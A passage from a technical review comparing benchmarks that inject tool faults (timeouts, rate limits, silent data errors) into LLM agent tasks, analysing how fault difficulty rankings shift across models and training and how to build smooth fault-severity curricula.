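The average drops in this table are calculated from the published results. The other two columns give the drops for two models that behaved differently. All figures are percentage points below the model's own score with working tools.

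| Fault type | Average of 21 models | o4-mini | TL-CodeLLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication error | 49.0 | 61.3 | 29.6 |
| Rate limit | 43.4 | 63.8 | 34.2 |
| Schema drift | 30.5 | 18.6 | 37.7 |
| Server error | 23.3 | 9.5 | 40.7 |
| Timeout | 15.0 | 8.5 | 34.7 |
| Malformed reply | 14.3 | 4.0 | 23.1 |

The average drop varies by about 35 points between error types. Averaged over the six types, it varies by about 24 points between models, leaving out one model that almost never recovered from anything. These results don't support Zhou and colleagues' remark that the differences between error types are small compared with the differences between models. Authentication errors or rate limits caused the largest drop in 20 of the 21 models. The exception was TL-CodeLLaMA-2, for which authentication errors were the second easiest of the six types. Each model's drop has a margin of error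 of roughly 9 points, so small differences mean little, but o4-mini's gap of more than 50 points between timeouts and rate limits is too large to be noise.

It is less clear that the models did anything wrong. The two faults that agents apparently handle worst, rate limits and authentication errors, are also the two for which an immediate retry is least reasonable. In the first case the agent is told that it has exceeded its limit per minute, and in the second that its credentials are invalid or expired. Stopping and telling the user seems sensible in both cases, but it scores zero. After a timeout, o4-mini made the correct call on 62.3% of tasks. After a rate limit it did so on 7.0%, perhaps because it treated the message as true.

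*Bench2Robust* has a milder form of the same problem. It draws each 403 independently, like any other fault, so the agent's credentials can work again on the next call without anyone renewing them. Neither benchmark's authentication error behaves like the refund agent's lapsed credentials, which stay lapsed until a person restores them.

The models failed in two ways. Zhou and colleagues classified 808 failures by one model with 3 billion parameters. In 47%, the model wrote text without calling a tool, often to say that the tool had failed and the user should try again later. In the other 53%, it called the wrong tool or used the wrong arguments, typically by changing an argument slightly before trying again. A slight change might be a reasonable response to a schema error, but the scoring still requires the original call.

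### Faults that last and faults that hide

ToolMaze independently varies whether a fault is explicit or silent and whether it is transient or permanent. An explicit fault might be an HTTP 404 error. Zhu and colleagues call silent faults implicit and give the example of a negative stock count after a delayed inventory update. A transient fault affects only the first call to the tool, so one retry always clears it. A permanent fault affects the tool for the rest of the episode, so the agent has to find another route or, if none exists, stop.

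Zhu and colleagues built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools and ran each task with working tools and with each of the four combinations, for 2,000 cases in total. They decided in advance which tool would fail and what it would return, so every model got the same fault. If a task offered several interchangeable tools, the fault hit whichever one the agent tried first, so the agent couldn't avoid it by luck. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

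The main measure is the recovery rate, which is the share of episodes in which the agent, having encountered the fault, retried, rerouted or stopped as the case required. The figures are averages over the nine models when the instructions warned them that tools might fail. Those for silent faults are calculated from the gaps the paper reports.

| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81.4% | 38.1% |
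| Silent | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Explicit transient faults were the easiest for the models and silent permanent faults the hardest, as expected, since silent permanent faults are harder both to notice and to recover from. The other two types are more useful to compare because neither is clearly worse on paper. An explicit permanent fault is easy to notice but hard to work around, while a silent transient fault is hard to notice but goes away with a single retry. The models recovered from explicit permanent faults about 10 points more often than from silent transient ones, so failing to notice the fault was the bigger obstacle for them.

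The effects of the two properties don't simply add up, though. Making an explicit fault permanent lowered recovery by 43 points, but making a silent fault permanent lowered it by only 10. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a floor effect, since recovery from explicit permanent faults was already so low that it had little room to fall further. It also makes sense that persistence matters less for silent faults, because an agent that doesn't suspect the first reply won't call the tool again and find out whether the fault lasted.

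How hard a fault is to handle also depends on the rest of the environment. Models recovered best when a failed tool had a direct substitute, worse in simple chains with no substitute, and worse still as tasks gained more branches and interacting alternatives. For the refund agent, a permanently broken look-up tool would be much easier to handle if another tool could find orders by customer name.

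Among the six models with public weights, each tenfold increase in parameters came with about 18 more points of success on working tools but only about 5 more points of recovery from tool failures. This trend is rough because the sample is so small.

### Why the rankings disagree

| | Chen and colleagues (*Bench2Robust*) | Zhou and colleagues (AgentRobustBench) | Zhu and colleagues (ToolMaze) |
|---|---|---|---|
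| Models with results by type | One, with 4 billion parameters | 21, mostly with 1.5 to 32 billion | Nine, including large proprietary ones |
| Where the fault strikes | Any call, with a 40% chance | The first call, always | A chosen tool that the task needs |
| Faults per episode | Up to five, of mixed types | One | One, or one per branch in the most complex tasks |
| Does calling again help? | Usually | The second call is what earns the credit | Always if transient, never if permanent |
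| Credit for stopping | None | None | Yes, if no other route exists |
| Measure | Task completed | Correct call on the next turn | Fault dealt with properly |
| Order, hardest first | Server error, malformed, timeout, authentication, schema drift, rate limit, partial, stale, factual error | Authentication, rate limit, schema drift, server error, timeout, malformed | Silent permanent, silent transient, explicit permanent, explicit transient |

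Results conflict most over silent faults, which were the easiest for the base model in *Bench2Robust* and the hardest in ToolMaze. One likely reason is that a silent fault does harm only if the agent uses the wrong value. ToolMaze puts the fault in a tool that the task needs, and later steps depend on its output. The *Bench2Robust* injector targets the kind of field that decisions often depend on, but it can put a fault in any call. If a customer only wants to change her address, a wrong price on the order makes no difference, and the agent passes without noticing. ToolMaze measures recovery instead of success, so an agent gets no credit for passing this way.

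The order in which faults arrive may exaggerate the effect. If the base model tends to quit after an explicit error, it will read late wrong prices mostly in episodes where no explicit error stopped it earlier, so silent faults would appear more often in episodes that were already going well. This would also help explain why factual errors seemed to get harder with hints, since an agent that survives explicit faults continues into longer, messier episodes and reads wrong prices there. Nobody has tested this explanation on the published data.

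Scores by fault type are harder to interpret when each episode contains several faults. Suppose the refund agent meets a timeout, a wrong price and a server error in one conversation and then fails. Chen and colleagues do not explain which row of their table that failure counts towards. If it counts towards all three, each row partly measures the effects of other faults in the same episodes. AgentRobustBench avoids this by injecting one fault per task, always at the same point. However, its tasks end after one retry, so it can't show how a fault affects the rest of a long conversation.

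*Bench2Robust* and AgentRobustBench share six fault types. The rank correlation between the base model's order of difficulty in *Bench2Robust* and the average order in AgentRobustBench is −0.66, on a scale from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly opposite ones, so the faults that were hard in one tended to be easy in the other. With hints, the correlation changes to +0.66. But with only six fault types, unrelated orders would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in six, so the change is weak evidence that the small model had the same difficulties as other models once it learned to retry.

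None of the three gives separate results for tools that read and tools that write, a distinction that matters a great deal for the refund agent. One AgentRobustBench task adds a lunch with friends to a calendar. If that call times out, the model earns full marks for immediately repeating it, and the scorer does not check whether the lunch is now in the calendar twice. The benchmark's small drop for timeouts (15 points) therefore shows that models repeat calls, not that repeating them was safe. A refund agent that did the same could score well and still pay customers twice.

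Other benchmarks can't settle the question because they cover too few of the same faults. Chen and colleagues compared nine earlier or concurrent projects against their own list of nine fault types. Only AgentRobustBench covers all six explicit types, and none covers stale data. By their count, ToolBench-X covers fewer than half of the nine types, and PlanBench-XL covers only server errors.

### The order changes as the agent learns

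Differences between benchmarks can't explain everything, because the order also changes within a single benchmark. The *Bench2Robust* table shows the same faults, the same injector and the same underlying model before and after training. Ranking the faults from hardest (1) to easiest (9) in each case, and taking the difference $d$ between the two ranks, gives the following:

| Fault type | Rank for base model | Rank after training, with hints | $d^2$ |
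|---|---|---|---|
| Server error | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Malformed reply | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Timeout | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Authentication error | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Schema drift | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Rate limit | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Partial data | 7 | 1 | 36 |
| Stale data | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Factual error | 9 | 7 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 94. With $n = 9$ fault types, Spearman's formula for the rank correlation gives

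$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 94}{9 \times 80} \approx 0.22$$

The order of difficulty for the base model is a poor guide to the order for the trained one. With nine items, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Partial data moved furthest, from third easiest to hardest. The model's pass rate on it rose from 20.6% to 33.6%, but the model improved more on nearly everything else. Hints alone also changed the order. The correlation between the base model's order and its order with hints is −0.23, and between the order with hints and the order after training it is 0.30.

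The gap in pass rate between the hardest and easiest faults also shrank, from 27.6 points for the base model to 10.9 with hints and 6.9 after training. These figures are calculated from the published pass rates, which are point estimates for a model trained only once. Chen and colleagues do not draw these conclusions.

The final 6.9-point spread may be only noise. If all 402 test tasks had counted once towards each fault type, a pass rate of about 37% would have a standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, of 2.4 points. Nine independent estimates with that error would usually spread over about 7 points even if all nine faults were equally hard. Pooling several test runs would make the chance spread smaller, and counting only the episodes in which a type occurred would make it larger. The base model's 27.6-point spread is far too wide to be chance. But five of its six explicit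 faults lie within 4 points of one another, so only its broad order is reliable, with server errors hardest, the other explicit faults clustered next, and the silent faults easiest.

The AgentRobustBench results include another example of an order of difficulty disappearing. Two of its models share the same 3-billion-parameter starting point, but one learned tool use by imitating examples and the other by reinforcement learning. The one trained by imitation almost never recovered from any error. It passed between 1.0% and 3.5% of tasks depending on the fault, so no fault was meaningfully harder for it than another. The one trained by reinforcement learning received identical messages but had a clear order of difficulty, passing 7.0% of tasks after a rate limit and 56.8% after a malformed reply.

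Training doesn't always change the order of the faults. Zhou and colleagues also trained a version of that second model on tasks with misleading tool descriptions, duplicate tool names and similar disturbances, but without any tool errors. Its pass rate rose for all six faults, and only server errors and schema drift swapped places in the order. In *Bench2Robust*, the order changed when the hints or the training dealt with the faults directly. The order may depend on whether training does this, but one case of each kind is not enough to establish the pattern. Direct training is the case that matters for a curriculum, which is meant to train the agent on the faults.

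The order of faults by difficulty therefore depends on the agent and its stage of training, as well as on the faults. A curriculum based on the untrained model's results that introduced the easiest of the nine types first would start with wrong prices and end with server errors. But with only hints added to its instructions, the same model did better after server errors (31.2%) than after wrong prices (29.2%).

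## Can severity be measured from results instead of assumed?

Image researchers had this problem before tool agents existed. Fog, blur and electronic noise all make a photograph harder to recognise, but they differ in kind, and nobody can work out in advance how much fog is as bad as a given amount of noise. The field first set severity levels by hand and has gradually moved towards measuring them from results.

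### Fifteen ways to spoil a photograph

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a test set called ImageNet-C by damaging photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for image classification. They used 15 types of damage, including noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, and gave each type five preset severity levels. They knew that the types were not equally hard. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. To average across types, they divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older classifier:

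$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

Here $E_{s,c}^f$ is the error rate of model $f$ on damage type $c$ at level $s$. The ratio is expressed as a percentage, so a score of 100 means the model makes as many errors as AlexNet.

This design assumes that AlexNet's errors show how hard a type of damage is for other models too. SqueezeNet, another early classifier, is a good check because its error rate on undamaged photographs is close to AlexNet's (41.8% against 43.5%). It made 34% more errors than AlexNet on JPEG-compressed images but 3% fewer on foggy ones, so JPEG compression was a much worse fault for SqueezeNet than for AlexNet.

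The baseline determines how much each type of corruption counts, although Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that "any baseline will do", even one that gets every image wrong. Suppose model A misclassifies 40% of foggy images and 20% of brightened ones, and model B misclassifies 24% and 32%. If the baseline's error rates are 80% and 40%, dividing each model's error rates by them gives an average of 50% for A and 55% for B, so A looks more robust. If the baseline gets every image wrong, the averages are 30% for A and 28% for B, so B looks more robust.

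The five levels were not comparable across types of damage either. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) needed equally hard types for one of its tests, so it kept only the four on which its starting model scored below 10% at level 5. In *SwordBench* (2026), Gaussian noise visibly hurt CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, from level 3, but shot noise did so only from level 4. Of 19 types of damage, only those two had a consistent effect across models.

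Training also changes difficulty. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found pictures with ImageNet-C's kinds of damage in a large web dataset, so models trained on such data have probably already seen them. They designed six more unusual distortions and used test results to tune the severity levels, so that accuracy falls gradually from near-perfect at the lowest level to chance at the highest, for either people or a standard vision model.

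Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, took measurement furthest. They divided ImageNet-C's severity levels into steps of 0.25 and applied two types of damage to each image. They then measured the accuracy of one reference model, a ResNet-50, on 5,000 images for every combination, or more than 463 million images in total. With these measurements, their benchmark can gradually replace motion blur with noise while keeping the reference model's accuracy near a target such as 17%. Amounts of different types of damage can therefore be matched by their effect on that model's accuracy. Press and colleagues report that accuracy also stayed stable for vision transformers, which have a different architecture, although one of them averaged 42.0%, compared with 17.3% for the ResNet-50.

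The same could be done for tools. A reference agent would attempt the same tasks under each fault, and two faults would count as equally severe if they lowered its pass rate equally. This is useful only if roughly the same faults would be equally severe for other agents and for the same agent later in training.

### Ability minus difficulty

Testing theory has a precise way to state this condition. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model of tests in which people of different ability answer questions of different difficulty. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1, and 27% has log-odds of −1. For an agent $a$ with ability $\theta_a$ facing a fault $f$ with difficulty $b_f$, the model is

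$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_a - b_f$$

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains that an item's difficulty is the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. An agent with ability 1 passes 73% of the time against a fault of difficulty 0, 50% against difficulty 1 and 27% against difficulty 2.

Subtracting the equations for two faults removes the agent from the result:

$$\ln\frac{P_1}{1-P_1} - \ln\frac{P_2}{1-P_2} = b_2 - b_1$$

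The model requires the difference in difficulty between any two faults to be the same for every agent. If the model holds, equal differences mean the same thing anywhere on the scale. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. This makes it an interval scale, which is what a range-widening curriculum needs.

Tasks also differ in difficulty, and the model can allow for that. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes a many-facet version with extra terms for factors such as task difficulty or grader strictness. For the refund agent, one term could cover the customer's request and another the fault.

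This version can be tested on ToolMaze, where permanence hurt recovery much more for explicit faults than for silent ones. Zhu and colleagues attributed this to a floor effect, which log-odds should mostly remove because they stretch differences near 0% and 100%. But permanence still lowers the log-odds of recovery by 1.96 for explicit faults and 0.58 for silent ones. So the effects of visibility and persistence don't simply add on this scale either, at least in averages over nine models.

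Researchers already apply these models to language-model benchmarks, with language models as the test-takers. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) fits the Rasch model to many language models' answers to estimate each question's difficulty, then compares the estimates with how several large models perform. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied 1,348 language models on 5,761 questions and found that the Rasch model missed a lot. For example, two models with 70 billion parameters differed by seven correct answers in total, but one was better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction. The Rasch model can't capture this difference because it gives two agents of equal ability the same chance on every question. Luo and colleagues therefore add a term for how well each model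 suits each question. This describes the data better, but it makes a question's difficulty depend on which model is answering.

### Two rows of a table

Chen and colleagues published enough results in *Bench2Robust* to test the requirement on tool faults. Timeouts and factual errors are a useful pair because timeouts are explicit and factual errors are silent. The log-odds are calculated from the published pass rates.

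| Agent | Timeout | Factual error | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.4% | 33.8% | 1.28 |
| With hints | 32.5% | 29.2% | −0.15 |
| With hints and reinforcement learning | 38.1% | 39.8% | 0.07 |

Under the Rasch model, the gap between timeouts and factual errors would be the same in all three rows. The base model's gap of 1.28 would then predict that the trained model, which passed 38.1% of tasks after timeouts, would pass 69% after factual errors. It actually passed 39.8%. The predicted rate is higher than even the 63.9% it passed with working tools.

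Sampling noise probably doesn't explain why the gap fell by 1.21 between the first and last rows. Chen and colleagues don't say how many episodes each figure is based on. If each were based on 402 independent episodes, one per test task, the standard error of that change would be about 0.23. Chance would be a reasonable explanation only if each figure came from around 60 episodes or fewer. An agent making eight calls would meet at least one timeout in about 39% of episodes and at least one factual error in about 34%, or roughly 157 and 135 of the 402 tasks, both well above 60. However, we can't tell from a single training run whether another run would give the same gap.

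The way the benchmark mixes faults is a more serious alternative explanation. The trained model's episodes were longer (13.4 steps versus 10.3), so more of them probably contained both a timeout and a factual error. If such an episode counts towards both rows, the two pass rates move closer together regardless of what the agent has learned about either fault.

Comparing agents on AgentRobustBench avoids this problem because the benchmark injects one fault per task. The gap between timeouts and rate limits is 3.1 in log-odds for o4-mini and less than 0.1 for TL-CodeLLaMA-2, a difference too large to be noise. Part of the difference may come from scoring that penalizes an agent for believing a rate-limit message, but a severity scale built on those scores would have the same flaw.

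No single set of difficulty numbers fits these agents, so the claim that "a timeout is 1.28 worse than a factual error" is true only of one model at one stage of training. More episodes would make the number more precise but wouldn't make it apply to other agents.

### The same failure for different reasons

A pass rate may also measure the wrong thing. *SSCBench* includes a fault in which an airline tool reports that it has changed a reservation but leaves the record unchanged. In one run, the agent tells the customer that her flight has changed and only then reads the record. In another, it reads the record first and still tells her that the flight has changed. The fault and the outcome are the same in both runs, but only in the second did the agent ignore evidence it had already seen.

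The study covers 1,191 runs with four silent faults and five agents. In the main analysis, agents met the false success report in 141 runs and relied on it in 101. In 17 of those 101 runs they had already seen the record that contradicted it, in 27 they saw the record only afterwards, and in 57 they never saw it. Two agents, deepseek-v4-pro and gpt-5.6-terra, relied on the false report every time, so a severity grade based on these results would be the same for both. But deepseek-v4-pro never looked at the record and needs to learn to check it, while gpt-5.6-terra usually looked too late and needs to learn to check sooner.

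Agents can also act on faulty data when the evidence of the fault is visible. A different fault moved a return flight's date earlier, so that it conflicted with the outbound date in the same reply. Agents used the wrong date in all 149 runs.

What an agent sees also varies by chance and with tool design. Among 89 cases that the same agent ran more than once, 11 changed category between runs, for instance from seeing the evidence in time to seeing it late. When the researchers removed a cue that prompted agents to read the reservation again, reliance on the false report rose from 76 of 115 runs to all 115. The fault was the same, so a severity score for it would partly measure the effect of the cue.

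The objection is strongest for silent faults, since a timeout message already shows that something went wrong. *SSCBench* also measures whether agents relied on false information rather than whether they completed the task. But a pass rate has the same problem, because it combines how often an agent looks for evidence with what it does after finding some. Recording when the contradicting evidence appeared in each run, as *SSCBench* recommends, would separate the two. This wouldn't make the comparison fair by itself, because agents that look early may also differ in other ways.

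### Four checks for a proposed scale

Anyone who proposes a severity scale for tool faults, whether from judgement or from measured results, can put it through four checks:

1. Monotone for each agent. As severity rises, no agent's pass rate should rise by more than noise allows.
2. The same order across agents. Agents that played no part in building the scale should find the same faults harder.
3. Stable through training. The order should hold for saved copies of the agent from early, middle and late in training, including training on the faults themselves.
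4. Spacing that predicts new results. Given a new agent's pass rate on one or two faults, the scale should predict its pass rate on the others.

A scale that passes the first three is ordinal, and passing the fourth justifies treating its distances as real. Each test episode should contain only one type of fault. The samples also have to be fairly large, because near a pass rate of 40%, detecting a difference of five percentage points at two standard errors takes about 770 episodes per fault type, or nearly 7,000 per agent for nine types.

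A scale taken from the base model's results on the nine *Bench2Robust* types fails the third and fourth checks, since the order and the gaps both changed with training. The fault rate does better. Chen and colleagues tested the base model, and the trained model with hints, at four rates on a single random seed:

| Chance of a fault per call | Base model | Trained, with hints |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53.2% | 62.2% |
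| 10% | 49.0% | 61.4% |
| 20% | 35.3% | 56.0% |
| 40% | 21.6% | 43.8% |

Both columns fall at every step, so the fault rate passes the first check here and, on this small evidence, the third. It fails the fourth, because raising it from 5% to 40% lowered the base model's log-odds by 1.42 and the trained model's by only 0.75, a difference of about three standard errors. A single ability score also can't describe the two models. They are almost level with working tools (64.3% and 63.9%), but at a 40% fault rate the trained model is 1.04 ahead in log-odds. Training seems to have improved recovery without improving general skill at the task, so a model of these results would need at least two abilities.

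Automatic domain randomization can tolerate this kind of failure better than a fixed schedule. It tests the current agent at the edge of the range before each time it moves that edge, so how much harder a step makes the task can change during training, as long as the order holds and no single step is too large.

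## Which fault parameters can be widened smoothly?

Three properties of a tool fault look like candidates for automatic domain randomization (ADR): the fault rate (how often calls go wrong), the delay (how long the tool takes to reply), and the persistence (how likely the fault is to recur when the agent calls again). All three are numerical quantities that are harmless at zero, and they are easier to widen smoothly than the degree to which a reply is corrupted. But each has a range where a small change makes a big difference to the agent.

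### Fault rate

Suppose each call fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that all $n$ calls in an episode work is $(1-p)^n$, so the share of episodes with at least one fault is

$$q = 1-(1-p)^n$$

A 2% chance of a fault on each call affects 6% of the refund agent's episodes, which have three calls each. It affects 33% of episodes with 20 calls and 87% of episodes with 100. A first step of 0.02 is therefore small for the refund agent but large for an agent that makes 100 calls.

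Raising the per-call fault rate $p$ has less effect when $p$ is already high. In a 20-call task, going from 2% to 4% adds 23 points to the share of affected episodes, $q$, but going from 20% to 22% adds only half a point, because nearly every episode already contains a fault. If a single fault is enough to make an episode fail, the pass rate falls in proportion to $q$, so equal steps in $p$ are very unequal steps in difficulty.

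A curriculum can instead take equal steps in $q$ and work out the fault rate from it:

$$p = 1-(1-q)^{1/n}$$

| Share of episodes with a fault ($q$) | Fault rate per call, 3 calls | Fault rate per call, 20 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 20.6% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 53.6% | 10.9% |

The choice also affects ordinary practice episodes, because ADR draws uniformly from inside the range. If it draws $p$ uniformly between 0 and 10.9%, about 69% of 20-call episodes have more than a 50% chance of containing a fault. If it draws $q$ uniformly between 0 and 90%, about 44% do.

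One difficulty is that $n$ depends on the agent. An agent that learns to retry makes more calls, so it meets more faults at the same fault rate, and the environment gets harder even though the range hasn't changed. The designer can avoid this by deciding once per episode, with probability $q$, whether a fault will occur and, if so, which of the tools the task needs will fail. ToolMaze (Zhu et al.), for example, chooses the failing tool in advance. The curriculum then controls $q$ exactly, but once $q$ reaches 1, it has to add more faults per episode to increase the difficulty.

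### What happens to pass rates as the fault rate rises

In the best available test, a sweep by Chen and colleagues in *Bench2Robust*, pass rates fell at each step as the fault rate rose from 5% to 40%. Including their results with working tools (64.3% for the base model and 63.9% for the trained model with hints) shows where pass rates fell most steeply. The table gives the average drop in pass rate, in percentage points, for each 2-percentage-point increase in the fault rate.

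| Fault rate | Base model | Trained, with hints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5% | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| 5% to 10% | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 10% to 20% | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 20% to 40% | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Chance could easily move the figures in the first two rows by a point or more, but the pass rates fall in different patterns in the two columns. The base model's pass rate fell fastest at the start, as it would if the first fault often ended the episode. Chen and colleagues measured pass rates of 53.2%, 49.0%, 35.3% and 21.6% for this model, close to the 55.9%, 48.6%, 36.7% and 21.0% given by the curve $64.3\,e^{-2.8p}$. We would expect such a curve if every fault had the same chance of ruining an episode, whatever had happened before. For an agent making eight calls, that chance would be about one in three.

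The trained model lost almost no performance until the fault rate passed 10%, possibly because an agent that retries loses a call only when several attempts fail in a row. If it tries up to four times, the chance of losing a given call is $p^4$, and over 20 calls the share of episodes with a lost call is about 0.2% at a 10% fault rate, 3% at 20% and 40% at 40%. Most of the difficulty is now at high fault rates instead of low ones. So $q$ is a good scale for an agent that fails at the first fault but a poor one for an agent that has learned to recover, and no fixed rescaling of $p$ will suit both.

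Even for the base model, $q$ stops being informative fairly early. With eight calls, a 20% fault rate affects 83% of episodes and a 40% rate affects 98%. Although $q$ rises by 15 points, the model lost more than a third of its remaining passes, presumably because the affected episodes had more faults in them.

Other studies vary the fault rate, or at least set it explicitly. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) has a "fault intensity" setting and tests agents on scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) rejects tool calls at random. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) compares an ordinary agent with one whose tool calls go through a checking wrapper. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* compares ways of recovering from faults. *ResiliBench* (Ao, Min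 and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 30 simulated tools an error model with set probabilities.

| Study | Levels | Result | Did performance fall steadily? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (*Bench2Robust*) | Fault on 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of calls | Base model: 31.6 points lower at 40% than at 5% | Yes, on one random seed |
| Gupta (*ReliabilityBench*) | Intensity 0 and 0.2 | 7.5 points lower for one agent design, 10.0 for another | Unknown, with only two levels |
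| *AgentCE-Bench* | 0, 10% and 30% of calls | Lower at 10%, lower again at 30% | Yes |
| *Verified Tool Calls* | Low, medium, high | Ordinary agent: 92% (low) to 64% (high) on one task; 100%, 96%, 96% on another | It fell on one task and was nearly flat on the other |
| *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators* | 0 to 50% of tool steps | Retry-only agent: 98.4% on average up to 30%, 86.7% at 40–50% | Yes, between the two groups |
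| Ao and colleagues (*ResiliBench*) | One base rate, 20% | 51.4% on average over seven models | Cannot tell from one level |

None of these results contradicts the idea that more faults are harder, but few of them test it well. The clearest example of a parameter that only looks smooth is Gupta's setting. Its four levels, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, put faults on 0%, 7.5%, 17.5% and 27.5% of calls, but the mix of fault types also changes with the level. At 0.1, the faults are timeouts, slow replies and empty replies. At 0.2, rate limits, partial data, changed interfaces and stale data replace the slow and empty replies. Level 0.3 adds suspended accounts, which no retry can fix. A step from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore changes both what goes wrong and how often, so if performance fell, nobody could tell which change was responsible.

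Gupta's comparison of single fault types suggests that the mix of fault types could matter as much as the fault rate. With the intensity fixed at 0.2, the pass rate was 98.75% when every fault was a timeout and 93.75% when every fault was a rate limit. This is weak evidence, because with 80 episodes per condition the difference is one failure against five.

The effect of raising a fault rate also depends on the tasks, so an increase that lowers success gradually on one set may lower it sharply on another. In *Verified Tool Calls*, the ordinary agent's success at activating a customer account fell by 28 points between the low and high fault levels, while its success on an invoice task barely changed. The published pass rates are all multiples of 4, which suggests 25 runs per condition, so the difference between 96% and 100% is probably one run. The paper attributes the contrast between tasks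 to duplicate actions. Its wrapper helps most where a careless retry can repeat an action, such as sending a message. In *AgentCE-Bench*, the tasks with more missing information and more misleading options were the most sensitive to rejected calls.

The self-healing study can be used to check the formula because one of its methods follows a fixed sequence of calls and never recovers. That method's failure rate is almost exactly the share of episodes that contain a fault, which averaged 20% at fault rates up to 30% and 51% at fault rates of 40% and 50%. Failures of the retry-only method rose much faster proportionally, from 1.6% to 13.3%, because the injector draws again on every retry, so a higher fault rate also makes the retries more likely to fail. The main benchmark uses simulated agents that follow set rules, so these results mostly confirm the arithmetic. In a small test with a live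 model, all three recovery methods completed every task, so there was no trend to measure.

*ResiliBench* shows that the fault rate alone doesn't determine how hard a task is. Ao and colleagues limit each task to 10 conversational turns, and a tool call succeeds about 80% of the time. If each turn allows one call and the agent retries every failure, it would finish a task that needs five successful calls 99% of the time, but one that needs eight only 68% of the time, because fewer turns are left for retries. At the same fault rate, the average success rate was 62.1% instead of 51.4% when the prompt included a detailed plan computed for unreliable tools.

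### Delay

A tool's delay can be increased in small steps, like a fault rate, but the effect jumps at the caller's time limit. Past that limit, the agent gets an error instead of a reply. If the limit is 30 seconds, raising a refund tool's delay from 29 to 31 seconds takes it from always working to never working.

The first 29 seconds of delay may make no difference to the agent. A language model produces no text while it waits for a tool, and a reply that took 29 seconds contains the same words as one that took one second. The model can't distinguish them unless the reply has a timestamp or something in the environment penalizes delay.

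ADR would handle this badly. It starts at zero delay and widens the range. The agent does exactly as well at each new edge because nothing it can observe has changed, so the range keeps widening until the edge crosses 30 seconds. Boundary sampling then holds the delay at that value for the whole episode, so every call times out, including the retries. The pass rate drops to about zero, and the range then alternately shrinks and grows around 30 seconds.

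The remedy is to draw each call's delay at random and widen the distribution. A simple choice is the exponential distribution, in which short delays are common and longer ones become steadily rarer. If the average delay is $m$ and the time limit is $T$, the share of calls that time out is

$$P(\text{timeout}) = e^{-T/m}$$

With a 30-second limit:

| Average delay | Calls that time out |
|---|---|
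| 5 seconds | 0.2% |
| 10 seconds | 5.0% |
| 15 seconds | 13.5% |
| 30 seconds | 36.8% |
| 60 seconds | 60.7% |

The timeout rate now rises gradually with the average delay instead of jumping. It rises fastest when the average delay is half the time limit, where an extra second adds 1.8 percentage points. The curriculum can also choose a timeout rate $p$ first, then set the average delay to $T/\ln(1/p)$. A 10% timeout rate needs an average delay of 13 seconds, and a 20% rate needs 18.6 seconds. Delay is then mostly another way to set the fault rate, and the formula for $q$ applies to it. Real services may have more very long delays than an exponential distribution predicts, which changes the numbers but doesn't bring back the jump.

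*Bench2Robust* returns its timeout messages at once and never runs the tool, so a retry can't duplicate an action that the first call completes late. With a real delay, a refund tool might still send the $60 at second 41, and if the agent had called again at second 31, the shop would pay twice. Delays drawn from a distribution can reproduce this hazard if the simulated tool finishes its work late instead of dropping it.

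The agent may also choose the time limit itself. *DeployBench* (2026), which tests agents on installing and running research software, found that GPT-5.3-Codex set a time limit on all of its shell commands and Gemini-3.1-Pro on only 2%. As a result, the tool much more often stopped waiting for Gemini-3.1-Pro's commands before they had finished. The same slow command can therefore be a fault for one model and an ordinary wait for another. Setting longer limits is a useful skill that agents can learn, but as they learn it, a delay range of 0 to 40 seconds can go from causing many timeouts to causing none. Measuring delay as a fraction of the current limit would keep the range meaningful, but it would also remove any reward for choosing a better limit.

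Late replies can do damage without any timeout message if the agent finishes before they arrive. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) describes a system in which a lead agent hands parts of a research question to other agents, which work like slow tools. In a run with GPT-5 on 1,266 difficult web-search questions, accuracy was 81.6% when all the delegated work came back, 64.1% when at least one delegated task had failed, and 52.2% when the system answered while a task was still running. The paper notes that the questions with unfinished work were harder, so the delay may explain only part of the gap.

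To train an agent to deal with delay below the time limit for single calls, the designer has to penalize that delay, for example by setting a deadline for the whole episode. Suppose the refund chat closes after 60 seconds, and the agent makes three calls in sequence with exponentially distributed delays. Ignoring the limit on single calls, the chat would close too early in 6% of episodes at an average delay of 10 seconds per call, 24% at 15 seconds and 42% at 20 seconds. This rate also rises smoothly, and the deadline gives the agent a reason to skip unnecessary calls. A simulated clock can track the delays, so training doesn't have to run in real time.

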